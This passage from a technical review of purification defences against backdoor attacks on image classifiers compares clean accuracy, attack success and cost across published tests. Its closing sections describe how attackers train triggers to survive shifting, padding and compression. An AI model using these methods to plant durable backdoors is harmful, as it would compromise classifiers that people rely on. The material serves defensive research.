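| GTSRB | 93.7 / 84.6 / 0.2 | 91.6 / 81.0 / 5.3 |
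| Imagenette | 84.4 / 82.6 / 0.3 | 79.4 / 77.7 / 6.1 |

The cartoons were fainter but had a higher ASR on every dataset. SemPurify still stopped most of the attacks, and its PA against them was the highest of the six defences compared.

The higher ASR could arise even if the tagger was not misled, because a cartoon's large areas of even colour survive blurring much better than random noise does, so more of the trigger would reach the generator. In the ablation, adding tags to the embedding slightly lowered the cartoon trigger's ASR, which also suggests that the tags were not the problem. The embedding is a likelier route, since tags alone left an ASR of only 0.3%. A direct test would compare the cartoon with a meaningless pattern of equal opacity and smoothness, and count how often "elephant" appears in the tags.

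## What purification costs in clean accuracy and computing time

Nearly all the defences described so far make the classifier less accurate on clean images, and most slow it down. These drawbacks apply to every input, but the defence helps only when an image contains a trigger. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is worth giving up, and the losses they measure vary widely between datasets.

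### Why stronger purification also damages content

Blurring removes fine detail from a bird's feathers as well as from a trigger. ZIP blurs an image by averaging blocks of pixels. Blocks of 2 × 2 keep 25% of the original pixel values, blocks of 4 × 4 keep 6.3%, and blocks of 8 × 8 keep 1.6%. After the 8 × 8 blur, a 256 × 256 photograph holds no more information than a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image.

A generative model can fill in the missing detail, but many different photographs have the same block averages. The model produces one that looks natural, which is good enough if all the natural-looking candidates show the same object, such as a truck. A better model lets the defender blur more strongly at the same clean accuracy, but it cannot recover a distinction that the blur has erased, such as whether a speed limit is 30 or 80. When they designed REFINE, Chen and colleagues argued more broadly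 that the trade-off is unavoidable as long as the labels keep their meaning.

A restoration network that preserves more of an image's content may also preserve more of the trigger. Miah and Bi ran Lite-BD on traffic signs with two different networks. Average CA was 90.6% with SwinIR and 82.6% with Real-ESRGAN, but SwinIR had lower PA (62.3% versus 68.0%) and higher ASR (27.7% versus 20.0%). The two networks enlarge images by different factors, which may explain part of the difference.

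### What happens as the strength increases

Shi and colleagues ran ZIP on Imagenette with three sizes of blur and with greyscale conversion. Each cell gives CA, PA and ASR in per cent.

| Attack | 2 × 2 blur | 4 × 4 blur | 8 × 8 blur | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 84.1 / 84.0 / 7.6 | 82.8 / 82.4 / 7.2 | 72.4 / 72.5 / 13.4 | 70.5 / 68.6 / 10.8 |
| Blended | 84.1 / 63.5 / 26.1 | 81.4 / 78.4 / 8.4 | 71.0 / 67.1 / 7.7 | 79.8 / 10.6 / 99.4 |
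| PhysicalBA | 90.2 / 79.9 / 22.9 | 87.3 / 86.5 / 10.9 | 76.6 / 76.4 / 19.4 | 76.7 / 74.9 / 17.5 |

Going from 2 × 2 to 4 × 4 lowered CA by one to three points and raised PA by 15 points for the blended trigger. Going from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 lowered CA by more than ten points in every test and also lowered PA. Greyscale conversion lowered CA for the blended trigger by six points and left the attack almost fully effective.

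The strongest blur also raised ASR for both patch attacks, partly because a damaged image can receive the attacker's label by mistake. About ten points of each ASR come from images that belong to the target class. For BadNets at 8 × 8, that leaves between three and four points, about what each wrong class would receive if the classifier's mistakes were spread evenly. PA and CA are also equal there, so the patch has probably stopped working. For PhysicalBA, more than nine points remain, over three times an even share. The classifier may be more likely to assign the attacker's label to any badly damaged image, in which case it would also mislabel more clean images.

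Sun and colleagues compared weak and strong versions of two simpler defences. The blur uses a 3 × 3 window with a σ of 0.5 or 1, and ShrinkPad shrinks small images by 4 or 8 pixels and large ones by 28 or 56. Each cell gives CA, then ASR, in per cent. The first two rows are for a trigger of one coloured pixel, and the others are averages over several patches.

| Test set | Weak blur | Strong blur | Weak ShrinkPad | Strong ShrinkPad |
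|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.0 / 99.4 | 65.6 / 3.5 | 91.5 / 51.3 | 88.3 / 64.5 |
| GTSRB | 98.6 / 96.9 | 97.9 / 0.2 | 98.0 / 57.9 | 94.1 / 69.4 |
| VGGFace2, 170 people | 95.5 / 100 | 95.2 / 89.4 | 93.8 / 62.5 | 88.3 / 38.3 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 88.4 / 83.9 | 84.8 / 60.9 | 88.4 / 52.1 | 86.7 / 36.0 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 81.2 / 96.1 | 76.0 / 33.1 | 80.0 / 46.0 | 77.2 / 22.5 |

The strong blur disabled the single-pixel trigger on both small-image datasets, but it lowered CA by 26 points on CIFAR-10 and by less than one point on GTSRB. Many of the GTSRB traffic signs were already small or blurry, so that classifier may have learned not to rely on fine detail. In the *Checkerboard* experiments, the same filter lowered CA on CIFAR-10 by only about one point, so classifiers for the same dataset can differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose to blur.

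Strengthening ShrinkPad always lowered CA, but on the small images it also made the attack more successful. With a single white pixel as the trigger on CIFAR-10, ASR rose from 42.6% to 87.5%. A larger setting gives the trigger a different size and a wider range of positions, but doesn't necessarily disrupt it more. A defender therefore can't assume that giving up accuracy will improve protection.

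### Losses when there is no backdoor

Most classifiers presumably have no backdoor, and purifying their inputs can only do harm. Sun and colleagues measured the effect by applying BDMAE to the inputs of clean classifiers. The table gives accuracy on clean images, in per cent.

| Test set | No defence | BDMAE, smaller autoencoder | BDMAE, larger autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 93.3 |
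| GTSRB | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.8 | 81.3 | 85.3 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.2 | 61.8 | 72.5 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.7 | 59.3 | 69.8 |

The effect on clean classifiers is minimal only in the first two rows, though the researchers describe it as minimal. With 50 ImageNet classes, the smaller autoencoder lowered accuracy by more than 22 points, raising the error rate from 15.8% to 38.2%. The larger autoencoder roughly halved that loss, to almost 12 points, so a better generative prior does help, but the remaining loss is still large.

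### Why similar classes and faces suffer most

The ImageNet pictures in that test are all the same size, so resolution does not explain why the accuracy loss grew with the number of classes. Adding classes usually adds pairs that differ only in small details. Sun and colleagues used the first 10, 50 or 100 classes in alphabetical order. If they ordered them by ImageNet's class codes, as is common, the first 50 are all fish, birds, amphibians and reptiles, including several similar-looking lizards. If restoring an image slightly changes a lizard's scales, it may no longer look like the right species.

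CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 allow a similar comparison, because both consist of 32 × 32 photographs but one has 10 classes and the other 100. In the BDFirewall experiments, Li and colleagues ran nine attacks on both. These are the average CA figures, with the loss in points in brackets:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 66.5 |
| ZIP | 76.7 (15.3) | 45.4 (21.1) |
| SampDetox | 86.3 (5.7) | 56.7 (9.8) |
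| BDFirewall | 88.0 (4.0) | 58.2 (8.3) |

All three defences reduced clean accuracy more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the classifier was already less accurate on CIFAR-100. ZIP turned 17% of the classifier's correct answers into mistakes on CIFAR-10 and 32% on CIFAR-100.

Faces are an extreme case because all classes share the same overall shape and differ in their features. A generator has learned what faces look like in general but not what a particular person looks like, so it may redraw a blurred nose realistically but in the shape of someone else's. Sun and colleagues attribute DiffPure's low accuracy on faces to such changes.

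A purified image's similarity to the original is a poor substitute for measuring CA. Yu and colleagues found that clean images had an average structural similarity of 0.93 after BDMAE, 0.86 after SemPurify, 0.70 after ZIP and only 0.15 after ShrinkPad. ShrinkPad scored low partly because it moves the whole picture, which a classifier can often tolerate. A high score can also mean that the defence has left the trigger in place, as Yu and colleagues note about BDMAE.

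### How common triggers must be

A defender who cares only about the total number of correct labels can calculate when purification pays. Let p be the share of inputs that carry a trigger, c the loss in CA and g the gain in PA. Purification loses c on the clean share and gains g on the triggered share, so the two balance when c·(1 − p) = g·p, which gives:

p = c / (c + g)

Yu and colleagues report that SemPurify lowered average CA on CIFAR-10 from 89.36% to 86.29% and raised average PA from 10.08% to 85.00%. So c is 3.07 points, g is 74.92 points and p is 3.07/77.99, or 3.9%. In a stream of 10,000 images, 100 of them triggered, purification would add about 304 mistakes on clean images and correct about 75 on triggered ones. With 400 triggered images, it would add about 295 mistakes and correct about 300.

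The same calculation gives these results for the other defences in that test:

| Defence | CA lost, in points | PA gained, in points | Break-even share of triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataElixir | 0.8 | 58.9 | 1.3% |
| BDMAE | 1.1 | 35.8 | 3.0% |
| SemPurify | 3.1 | 74.9 | 3.9% |
| SampDetox | 11.2 | 64.4 | 14.9% |
| ZIP | 13.7 | 61.6 | 18.2% |
| ShrinkPad | 24.1 | 33.4 | 41.9% |

DataElixir gives more correct labels than SemPurify when fewer than about 12% of inputs carry triggers, but SemPurify gives more above that share, so a defence with a low break-even point is not necessarily the best choice. SemPurify's break-even share also depends on the dataset. It is 3.7% on Imagenette and 8.3% on GTSRB.

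These figures assume the classifier has a backdoor. If only one classifier in ten has one, and purification lowers the accuracy of the clean ones just as much, then triggers would have to appear in about 39% of the inputs to the affected classifiers for SemPurify to improve accuracy overall. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would use a trigger far less often than that. On accuracy alone, purifying every input is therefore hard to justify in most settings.

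### Why a targeted error counts for more

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but an attacker with a backdoor chooses when the classifier makes an error and which wrong label it gives. If an office door's camera fails to recognise an employee, the employee can try again, but a stranger with the trigger who is classified as the director can open the door at will.

Suppose a targeted error does w times as much harm as an ordinary one. In the SemPurify example, nearly all errors on triggered images are targeted without purification, which replaces most of them with correct labels and some with ordinary errors. The break-even share falls from 3.9% to 0.35% if w is 10, and to about 0.035%, or one input in 2,900, if w is 100.

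The value of w depends on the use and is not always high. A car that misreads a stop sign is in equal danger whether a sticker or a bad restoration caused the mistake, so three more errors per hundred clean signs could do more harm than a rare attack.

### Time and memory per image

Yu and colleagues timed six defences on 50 Imagenette photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, using one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The third column shows how many days one A100 would need for a million images, calculated from their times.

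| Defence | Seconds per image | Days per million images | Peak memory, in megabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 0.0047 | 0.05 | 101 |
| BDMAE | 0.21 | 2.4 | 452 |
| SemPurify | 0.51 | 5.9 | 5,765 |
| ZIP | 1.04 | 12 | 1,579 |
| SampDetox | 12.2 | 141 | 1,737 |
| DataElixir | 15.3 | 177 | 1,632 |

Most of the differences come from how often each defence runs a large network. ShrinkPad runs none. ZIP needs 20 steps of its diffusion model, while SampDetox needs up to 140. SemPurify is faster than ZIP but uses more than three times as much memory, because it loads a complete text-to-image model. It still fits on an ordinary graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

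Miah and Bi timed Lite-BD in a separate comparison on small CIFAR-10 images. It took an average of 0.05 seconds, compared with 1.70 for ZIP and 6.17 for SampDetox. Two of the ten attacks inflate the gap between Lite-BD and ZIP. ZIP does the same work on every image, yet its time rose from about 1 second to 2.4 for one attack and 6.4 for the other, which suggests that something else was slowing the machine. Without those two attacks, Lite-BD was about 21 times as fast as ZIP, rather than the 34 times that Miah and Bi report.

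Lite-BD's average time may also underestimate the time needed in ordinary use. It took 0.02 seconds against BadNets, where rescaling usually changes the label and ends the search, but 0.12 seconds against the smooth LF trigger, which requires searching through frequency bands. Most clean images keep their label after rescaling and go through that search too, so 0.12 seconds is probably the better estimate for a stream of mostly clean images.

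Querying the classifier can also cost money, because many online services charge per query. With its default settings, BDMAE submits nearly 50 versions of each image. Li and colleagues designed BDFirewall to make no queries, partly because of this expense.

Researchers also disagree on whether ZIP or BDMAE is faster. Yu and colleagues found that ZIP took five times as long as BDMAE, whereas Shi and colleagues report that it is three times as fast. Image size probably explains much of the difference. ZIP's diffusion model works on 256 × 256-pixel images, so Shi and colleagues, who timed small CIFAR-10 images, could tile 64 of them into one and purify them together. Tiling made ZIP 33 times as fast. It doesn't help when images are already that large or when a system must classify each image before the next one arrives.

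### Purifying only suspicious images

A fast detector could reduce both the accuracy loss and the computing time by sending only suspicious images to the purifier. Suppose a detector catches 90% of triggered images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and SemPurify purifies only the flagged images. The loss in CA falls from 3.1 points to about 0.15, and the break-even share from 3.9% to about 0.2%. The average purification time falls to about 0.03 seconds per image. But ASR rises from 1.2% to about 11%, so an attacker who can vary the image and try again would probably soon succeed.

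Shi and colleagues tested this arrangement with a detector called SCALE-UP on a set of images of which 5% carried triggers, and they report that ZIP became 39 times as fast. However, a detector that caught every trigger would send at least 5% of the images to the purifier, which limits the speedup to a factor of 20. Unless the researchers also used tiling or another shortcut, the purifier received fewer than 2.6% of the images, so the detector missed about half of the triggers and part of the time saved came from leaving attacks in place.

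The detector must also take less computing time than the purifier. DataElixir is the slowest defence in the table because it regenerates every image repeatedly before deciding whether to flag it.

False alarms can also reduce clean accuracy substantially. Lite-BD returns the original image if no operation changes the label, so all the accuracy it loses on clean images comes from false alarms. On GTSRB, Miah and Bi measured a CA of 93.3% without a defence and 82.6% with the Real-ESRGAN version, so false alarms replaced correct labels with wrong ones for at least one clean sign in ten.

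### Tests that would settle the dispute

Most published comparisons use one strength per defence, so a method with high CA may just have a gentler setting. A fairer test would vary the strength of every defence and plot CA against ASR and PA. The researchers would have to fix all other settings before they knew the attack. If one defence had a higher PA and a lower ASR than the others at every level of CA, it would be better however a user weighs the three measures. If the curves crossed, the best choice would depend on the application.

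The test should include classifiers without a backdoor and tasks with at least a hundred similar classes, such as faces or bird species, because results on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence about such tasks. If a defence stopped both patch and whole-image triggers on these tasks while losing no more than one percentage point of accuracy, it would show that the loss of accuracy is largely avoidable. To compare speed, researchers would have to run the defences on the same machine with mostly clean images, both singly and in batches, and include the time for detection and classifier queries.

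## Why tests of the same defence disagree

Each paper that proposes a purifier ranks its own method first, so the rankings can't all be right. Several of these papers test the same older defences against attacks with the same names, and their results for the same defence and attack often differ by more than the gaps between the methods they rank.

BadNets on CIFAR-10 is the test that most of them share. Each cell gives CA, PA and ASR in per cent.

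| Tester | Patch, in pixels | ShrinkPad | ZIP | SampDetox | Tester's own defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 2 × 2 | 62.9 / 63.1 / 9.3 | 79.0 / 79.1 / 5.5 | Not tested | ZIP |
| Yu and colleagues | 2 × 2 | 58.0 / 57.9 / 2.9 | 82.6 / 82.1 / 0.9 | 77.5 / 76.1 / 1.0 | SemPurify: 86.7 / 86.2 / 0.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 3 × 3 | Not tested | 74.7 / 17.3 / 81.1 | 86.6 / 71.9 / 14.1 | BDFirewall: 87.1 / 84.7 / 2.4 |
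| Miah and Bi | 6 × 6 | 69.9 / 38.6 / 49.5 | 88.6 / 2.2 / 100 | 76.3 / 3.4 / 98.8 | Lite-BD: 86.5 / 91.1 / 2.4 |

The ASR against ZIP ranges from 0.9% to 100%. The difference between the first two rows may come only from whether the researchers counted images that really belong to the target class, as Shi and colleagues evidently did.

Yu and colleagues copied ZIP's attack settings, and most of their ZIP results are close to the originals. For the blended trigger, PA on CIFAR-10 was 58.1%, compared with 58.0% in the original test, but PA on GTSRB was 66.6%, compared with 81.3%. Both papers come from the University of Georgia, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated groups would be.

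### Larger patches

In the table, ZIP and SampDetox both do worse as the patch grows from 0.4% of the image to 0.9% and then 3.5%. Miah and Bi suggest that the diffusion models may reconstruct a 6 × 6 patch. They did not test this, but it is plausible given how the two defences work.

A diffusion model predicts each pixel largely from the pixels around it. No pixel in a 2 × 2 patch is surrounded by other patch pixels, so the background influences every part of the patch. A 3 × 3 patch has one surrounded pixel and a 6 × 6 patch has 16. The model can therefore redraw the inside of a large patch from the patch's own colours, as it would a small object.

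ZIP's blurred guide also keeps the coarse pattern of a 6 × 6 patch, because the patch fills several of the blocks that ZIP averages. SampDetox has a similar weakness, since it adds little of its strong noise to a patch that its first stage has restored faithfully.

Another possible explanation is that the classifier learns a large trigger more firmly and responds even to a damaged copy. Comparing the patch before and after purification would help distinguish the two explanations, because the patch should be nearly intact if it was reconstructed.

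Results on larger photographs show that size can't be the only cause. Li and colleagues list a 3 × 3 grid as their BadNets trigger and resize Imagenette photographs to 160 × 160 pixels. After ZIP, the ASR was 80.1%. Shi and colleagues used a 9 × 9 patch on 256 × 256 photographs, which covers more of the image, and ZIP reduced the ASR to 7.6%. Unless Li and colleagues enlarged their grid for these photographs, the smaller trigger survived better. The two tests also used different classifiers and trigger patterns, and Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images, while Shi and colleagues poisoned 5%.

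Even the colour of a patch can reverse a result. Sun and colleagues applied their stronger ShrinkPad setting to CIFAR-10 images with 3 × 3 patches, and ASR was 3.2% for white patches and 88.3% for coloured ones. White areas are common in ordinary photographs, so a classifier may have to learn where a white patch sits, whereas it may recognise an unusual colour pattern anywhere. The description "BadNets with a 3 × 3 patch" is not precise enough to repeat a test, because it omits the patch's colour.

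### The same purifier on different backdoors

The purifier is almost the same in one comparison, because the last tier of BDFirewall copies SampDetox's first stage, which uses only light noise. Yang and colleagues, who designed SampDetox, and Li and colleagues, who followed its configuration, both measured this stage alone on CIFAR-10. The table gives the remaining ASR in per cent.

| Attack | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
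|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| BadNets | 6.6 | 95.0 |
| Blended | 1.9 | 53.1 |
| TrojanNN | 46.9 | 99.9 |
| SIG | 92.3 | 98.9 |

The two tests agree on WaNet's faint warp and SIG's stripes but disagree on the three attacks in between. Since the purification step is nearly identical in both, most of the difference probably comes from the triggers or from how firmly each classifier learned them. The same defence with light noise can therefore look effective or useless depending on which backdoored classifier a paper uses.

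Papers also use the name "Blended" for different triggers. Shi and colleagues mix random noise into the whole image, Li and colleagues mix in a Hello Kitty picture, and Sun and colleagues use the faint corner patch described earlier.

### ShrinkPad on traffic signs

ShrinkPad's CA on GTSRB classifiers with a BadNets backdoor ranges from 9.1% to 97.5%, even though ShrinkPad contains no neural network.

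| Tester | Classifier | CA without defence | CA with ShrinkPad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 4 pixels | ResNet-18 | 98.5 | 97.5 |
| Sun and colleagues, 8 pixels | ResNet-18 | 98.5 | 92.8 |
| Shi and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 96.5 | 78.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 98.3 | 41.8 |
| Miah and Bi | VGG-11 | 94.7 | 9.1 |

The padding setting explains some of this difference. In Sun and colleagues' tests, shrinking the signs by 8 pixels lowered CA by almost five points more than shrinking them by 4. But CA still stayed above 92% at the stronger setting, so padding alone is unlikely to explain a CA of 42% or 9%.

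How the classifier was trained probably matters more. GTSRB signs are usually near the centre of the picture, and a network that has never seen a shifted sign may not recognise one. Shi and colleagues also tested ShrinkPad on a GTSRB classifier attacked with PhysicalBA, which uses transformed images in training, and measured a CA of 97.4%. That is 19 points higher than for their BadNets classifier, which has the same network design. Yu and colleagues measured only 43.9% for their PhysicalBA classifier, so the two teams evidently trained it or set up the defence differently.

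The network's design also affects the results. Sun and colleagues reported that, on faces, the stronger ShrinkPad setting lowered CA by 7 points for a ResNet-50 and by 19 for a VGG-16. Miah and Bi's VGG-11 is from the same family as the VGG-16, but their average CA with ShrinkPad over ten GTSRB classifiers was only 8.2%, which is low enough that the set-up may have contained an error. It would be unwise to cite that figure as ShrinkPad's normal effect on CA.

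### What the diffusion model has seen

SampDetox's clean accuracy on GTSRB under BadNets was 54.8% in Yu and colleagues' test and 89.2% in Miah and Bi's. The difference probably comes from the defence's access to data from the task. Yu and colleagues gave no defence any clean images from the task, because they assume a black-box defender who has none. Miah and Bi say that the diffusion models for SampDetox and ZIP were trained on the evaluation datasets. Yang and colleagues had already found a similar gap on faces.

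This choice is enough to reverse a ranking. Yu and colleagues measured an average PA of 75.3% for ZIP and 47.0% for SampDetox over all attacks on GTSRB, while Miah and Bi measured 70.3% for ZIP and 78.3% for SampDetox. Both comparisons can be valid. The first applies to a defender with no clean traffic signs, and the second to one who has enough of them to train a diffusion model.

A well-matched model may restore a trigger more faithfully along with the content. This would fit ZIP's results in the first table, where the test with the highest CA also had the highest ASR. However, Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 81.1% with the public OpenAI model that ZIP's designers recommend, so ZIP can fail even when the model was not trained on CIFAR-10.

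Testers can fit small images to the resolution of OpenAI's model by tiling them, as Shi and colleagues suggest, or by enlarging them, as Sun and colleagues did for DiffPure. The choice matters for ZIP because an enlarged image needs a larger blur. If a tester copies each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image into an 8 × 8 block, a 2 × 2 blur only averages identical pixels and removes nothing.

### Sampling error and tuning

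Small samples can explain only small disagreements between tests. Sun and colleagues tested DiffPure on 500 images and measured an ASR of about 16% on CIFAR-10, with a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. Sampling error could not plausibly account for the difference between an ASR of 1% and one of 100%.

Results can also differ within a single paper. Miah and Bi report that Lite-BD left an ASR of 1.6% for the smooth LF trigger and 35.6% for SIG in their main experiment. In their test of the separate stages, on 1,000 images per attack, the complete defence left 11.1% for LF and 22.6% for SIG. Chance would usually move these second figures by no more than three points. Some other condition probably changed, so a ten-point lead in such a table is weak evidence that one defence is better.

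Researchers also know their own method best and have more reason to tune it. Shi and colleagues chose ZIP's guidance setting separately for patch and blended triggers, whereas Li and colleagues ran SampDetox with its default noise levels. SampDetox's average PA on CIFAR-10 was 84.2% in its designers' test, but 74.5% when retested by Yu and colleagues, about 52% by Li and colleagues and 49.8% by Miah and Bi, although the tests used different attacks.

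Researchers who test a rival's defence don't always report worse results than its developers did, though. Yang and colleagues measured an average PA of 76.8% for ZIP on CIFAR-10, higher than the 72.5% reported by Shi and colleagues, who developed ZIP. The two averages cover different attacks, but the higher figure still suggests that not every tester puts competing defences at a disadvantage.

### Results that agree across papers

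Some findings survive all these changes of set-up:

- **BDMAE stops small patches.** Its ASR for such patches on CIFAR-10 was about 1% in the tests by Sun and colleagues, Shi and colleagues and Yu and colleagues.
- **BDMAE does not repair images with noise blended over the whole picture.** Shi and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.9%. Yu and colleagues measured only 30.5%, but PA was 30.1%, so most images still received a wrong label.
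- **SampDetox disables WaNet's warp.** ASR on CIFAR-10 was between 0.5% and 5.6% in four papers, and PA was between 74% and 89%.
- **ZIP does not stop SIG's stripes.** Its ASR on CIFAR-10 was 92.7% in the test by Li and colleagues and 92.0% in the one by Miah and Bi.

SampDetox's performance against SIG is unsettled. The attack success rate was 11.0% in its designers' test, but 30.7% and 95.3% in two retests. Two papers report that ZIP is weak against patches larger than 2 × 2 on CIFAR-10, but only Miah and Bi report that both diffusion defences fail almost completely against a 6 × 6 patch.

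The results for BDFirewall, Lite-BD and SemPurify come from the researchers who designed them. The evidence for DataElixir on incoming images comes from the retest by Yu and colleagues. The newer defences may work as well as reported, but SampDetox also looked strong until other groups tested it.

### A test that could rank them

Shi and colleagues, Yu and colleagues and Li and colleagues all used the BackdoorBox software, but their tests still differed because they trained different classifiers on different triggers. A fair test would start with a public set of trained classifiers, so that every defence can be tested against the same backdoors. For each dataset, the triggers should include white and coloured patches from 2 × 2 to at least 6 × 6 pixels, and several whole-image triggers. Only one property should change at a time. Training several classifiers for each trigger would show how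 much results vary between training runs.

Some of the classifiers without a backdoor should be trained on shifted images and some should not. Comparing the two groups would show whether a loss of CA comes from the defence or from a classifier that can't tolerate small shifts.

Testers should compare defences across a range of strengths and fix all other settings in advance. They should run each diffusion defence twice, once with a public model and once with a model trained on clean images from the task, and compare each version only with defences that have the same access to data. A retest should first reproduce the original paper's result on the trigger that paper used. If it can't, readers can't tell whether a poor result comes from a weak defence or a faulty reimplementation.

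Fixed triggers would still favour a defence designed with them in mind. The test therefore needs an adaptive attack for each purifier, in which the attacker knows the method and trains a trigger to survive it. The purifier's designers have little incentive to make this attack strong, so someone else should build it.

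## Triggers made to survive geometric changes and compression

Shifting, blurring or compressing an image takes little computation and stops many triggers, but researchers disagree about why it works. Triggers may be fragile by nature, because a classifier learns one exact pattern and responds to little else. Or the attackers in tests of these defenses may have carelessly trained the classifier on only one version of the trigger.

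A general argument favours the second explanation. A transformation is useful to a defender only if the classifier can still tell a frog from a truck afterwards. Some differences between images must therefore survive the transformation, and an attacker who knows it can build a trigger from them. The argument does not establish how much harder this is for the attacker, who may need a more visible trigger, more poisoned images or control over the training itself.

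### Training on a moving trigger

When Li and colleagues proposed ShrinkPad in 2020, they also described how an attacker could defeat it. The attacker flips, shrinks and shifts the poisoned images at random before the classifier trains on them. The classifier then sees the trigger in many positions and sizes, and has to learn what these versions have in common. In essence, training minimises the average loss over all the transformations the attacker expects:

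E_θ[L(C(T_θ(x′)), y_t)]

Here x′ is a triggered image, T_θ is a transformation with random settings θ, C is the classifier, y_t is the attacker's label and L is the loss. Training on the clean images continues as usual. Computing the full average would take too long, so each poisoned image gets one random transformation at a time.

Expectation over transformation, a technique for making adversarial examples that still work when the view changes, uses the same averaging. The maker of an adversarial example has to adjust the image to fool an existing classifier, but a backdoor attacker can leave the trigger unchanged and let training adjust the classifier.

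The table gives ASR on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for the original triggers and for those trained with random transformations.

| Attack | Network | Original, ShrinkPad-4 | Transformed, no defence | Transformed, flip | Transformed, ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | VGG-19 | 1.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BadNets | ResNet-34 | 1.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blended patch | VGG-19 | 1.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.7 |
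| Blended patch | ResNet-34 | 1.8 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Label-consistent | VGG-19 | 3.7 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Label-consistent | ResNet-34 | 4.8 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 98.7 |

ShrinkPad surrounds the image with black, so the classifier could have learned the black border as a second trigger. Li and colleagues ruled this out by transforming the clean training images in the same way.

Only the label-consistent attack became less effective. Without a defence, its ASR on VGG-19 fell from 95.6% for the original version to 86.0%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small number of poisoned images. The attack altered a quarter of the target class, or 2.5% of the training set, whereas the other two altered 20% to 25% of the whole set. A more varied trigger takes more examples to learn, so an attacker who can poison only a few images is less able to make it robust.

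A printed trigger's size and position in a photograph also depend on where the photographer stands, so Li and colleagues expected training on transformed triggers to help with physical ones. The classifier trained on a fixed patch had recognised photographs of printed, triggered images correctly, but the one trained on transformed patches labelled them all "deer", the attacker's choice, whether taken from near or far. The photographs are examples, and the paper gives no success rate. *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to clean-label attacks with a trigger designed to tolerate real-world variation, and reports that it worked on physical objects.

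### One result that does not fit

Later papers call the transformed patch attack PhysicalBA and use it to test other defences, poisoning only 5% of the training images. Two papers report that PhysicalBA's attack success rate stayed near 90% on CIFAR-10 after ShrinkPad was applied, but on traffic signs one reports 100% and the other 3%.

The CA of these classifiers under ShrinkPad also differed widely on traffic signs, which suggests a reason. The table compares BadNets and PhysicalBA classifiers under ShrinkPad, in per cent.

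| Tester | Dataset | CA, BadNets | CA, PhysicalBA | ASR, PhysicalBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues (2023) | CIFAR-10 | 62.9 | 82.8 | 90.5 |
| Shi and colleagues (2023) | GTSRB | 78.3 | 97.4 | 100 |
| Shi and colleagues (2023) | Imagenette | 71.2 | 90.2 | 96.8 |
| Yu and colleagues (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 58.0 | 91.5 | 91.1 |
| Yu and colleagues (2026) | GTSRB | 41.8 | 43.9 | 3.0 |
| Yu and colleagues (2026) | Imagenette | 71.8 | 89.9 | 85.3 |

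In five of the six comparisons, the PhysicalBA classifier was at least 18 points more accurate on transformed clean images than the BadNets one. In the sixth, the gap was only two points. The PhysicalBA classifier there apparently never learned to cope with shifted signs, so the random transformations were probably missing from its training or too weak to have an effect. If so, the attack was effectively an ordinary fixed patch, and the 3% is not evidence that ShrinkPad can stop PhysicalBA.

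On Imagenette, ShrinkPad made the attack more successful in both papers, raising ASR from 69.1% to 85.3% in the test by Yu and colleagues. It also made the label-consistent attack on VGG-19 more successful. These classifiers learned the trigger from shrunken and shifted images, and ShrinkPad shrinks and shifts incoming images in the same way.

### Keeping the features the same after compression

*Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) applies similar reasoning to compression. An attacker who controls the training shows the classifier each triggered image together with a compressed copy. Besides the usual loss, training penalises the distance between the two sets of features:

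‖E(x′) − E(x′_c)‖

E gives the values in one of the network's last layers, and x′_c is the compressed copy of the triggered image. When the distance between the two images' values is small, compression no longer changes the label the network assigns. The researchers chose the last layers because early layers respond more to fine detail, which compression alters most.

The tests covered JPEG, JPEG2000 and WebP, three common formats that compress images by different methods. JPEG and WebP were set to quality 50 out of 100. Each cell gives the ASR in per cent for JPEG, JPEG2000 and WebP, in that order.

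| Dataset | Trigger | Ordinary attack | Compression-resistant attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 6.6 / 6.2 / 4.0 | 98.8 / 97.7 / 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | The word "TEST" | 85.6 / 86.3 / 86.8 | 99.4 / 98.7 / 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | TrojanNN | 54.7 / 79.8 / 75.4 | 99.7 / 99.9 / 99.7 |
| VGGFace | Noise | 11.5 / 14.6 / 12.9 | 81.8 / 98.5 / 98.5 |
| VGGFace | The word "TEST" | 96.1 / 95.3 / 95.1 | 99.5 / 96.1 / 99.1 |
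| VGGFace | TrojanNN | 96.6 / 96.4 / 96.3 | 99.7 / 99.7 / 99.7 |

Compression cut the ordinary attack's success rate to below 10% only for the noise trigger on CIFAR-10, although the researchers' summary applies this result to the ordinary attack in general. On faces, the word trigger and the TrojanNN pattern kept success rates of 95% or more after compression, without any special training. This fits the earlier finding that compression mainly removes faint, fine detail.

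The new training made a large difference mainly for the noise trigger, and it lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by only about one point. On CIFAR-10, the attack lost almost nothing to JPEG compression at qualities above 30, but on faces the noise trigger still did poorly at qualities below 50. A defender could compress images that much, but the classifier would then have to classify badly degraded faces.

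It isn't clear how much the feature matching contributes, because the ordinary attack lacked both feature matching and the compressed copies. The number of copies does matter, as ASR on CIFAR-10 after JPEG was 75.0% with 300 copies and 95.0% with 600.

### Compression before training

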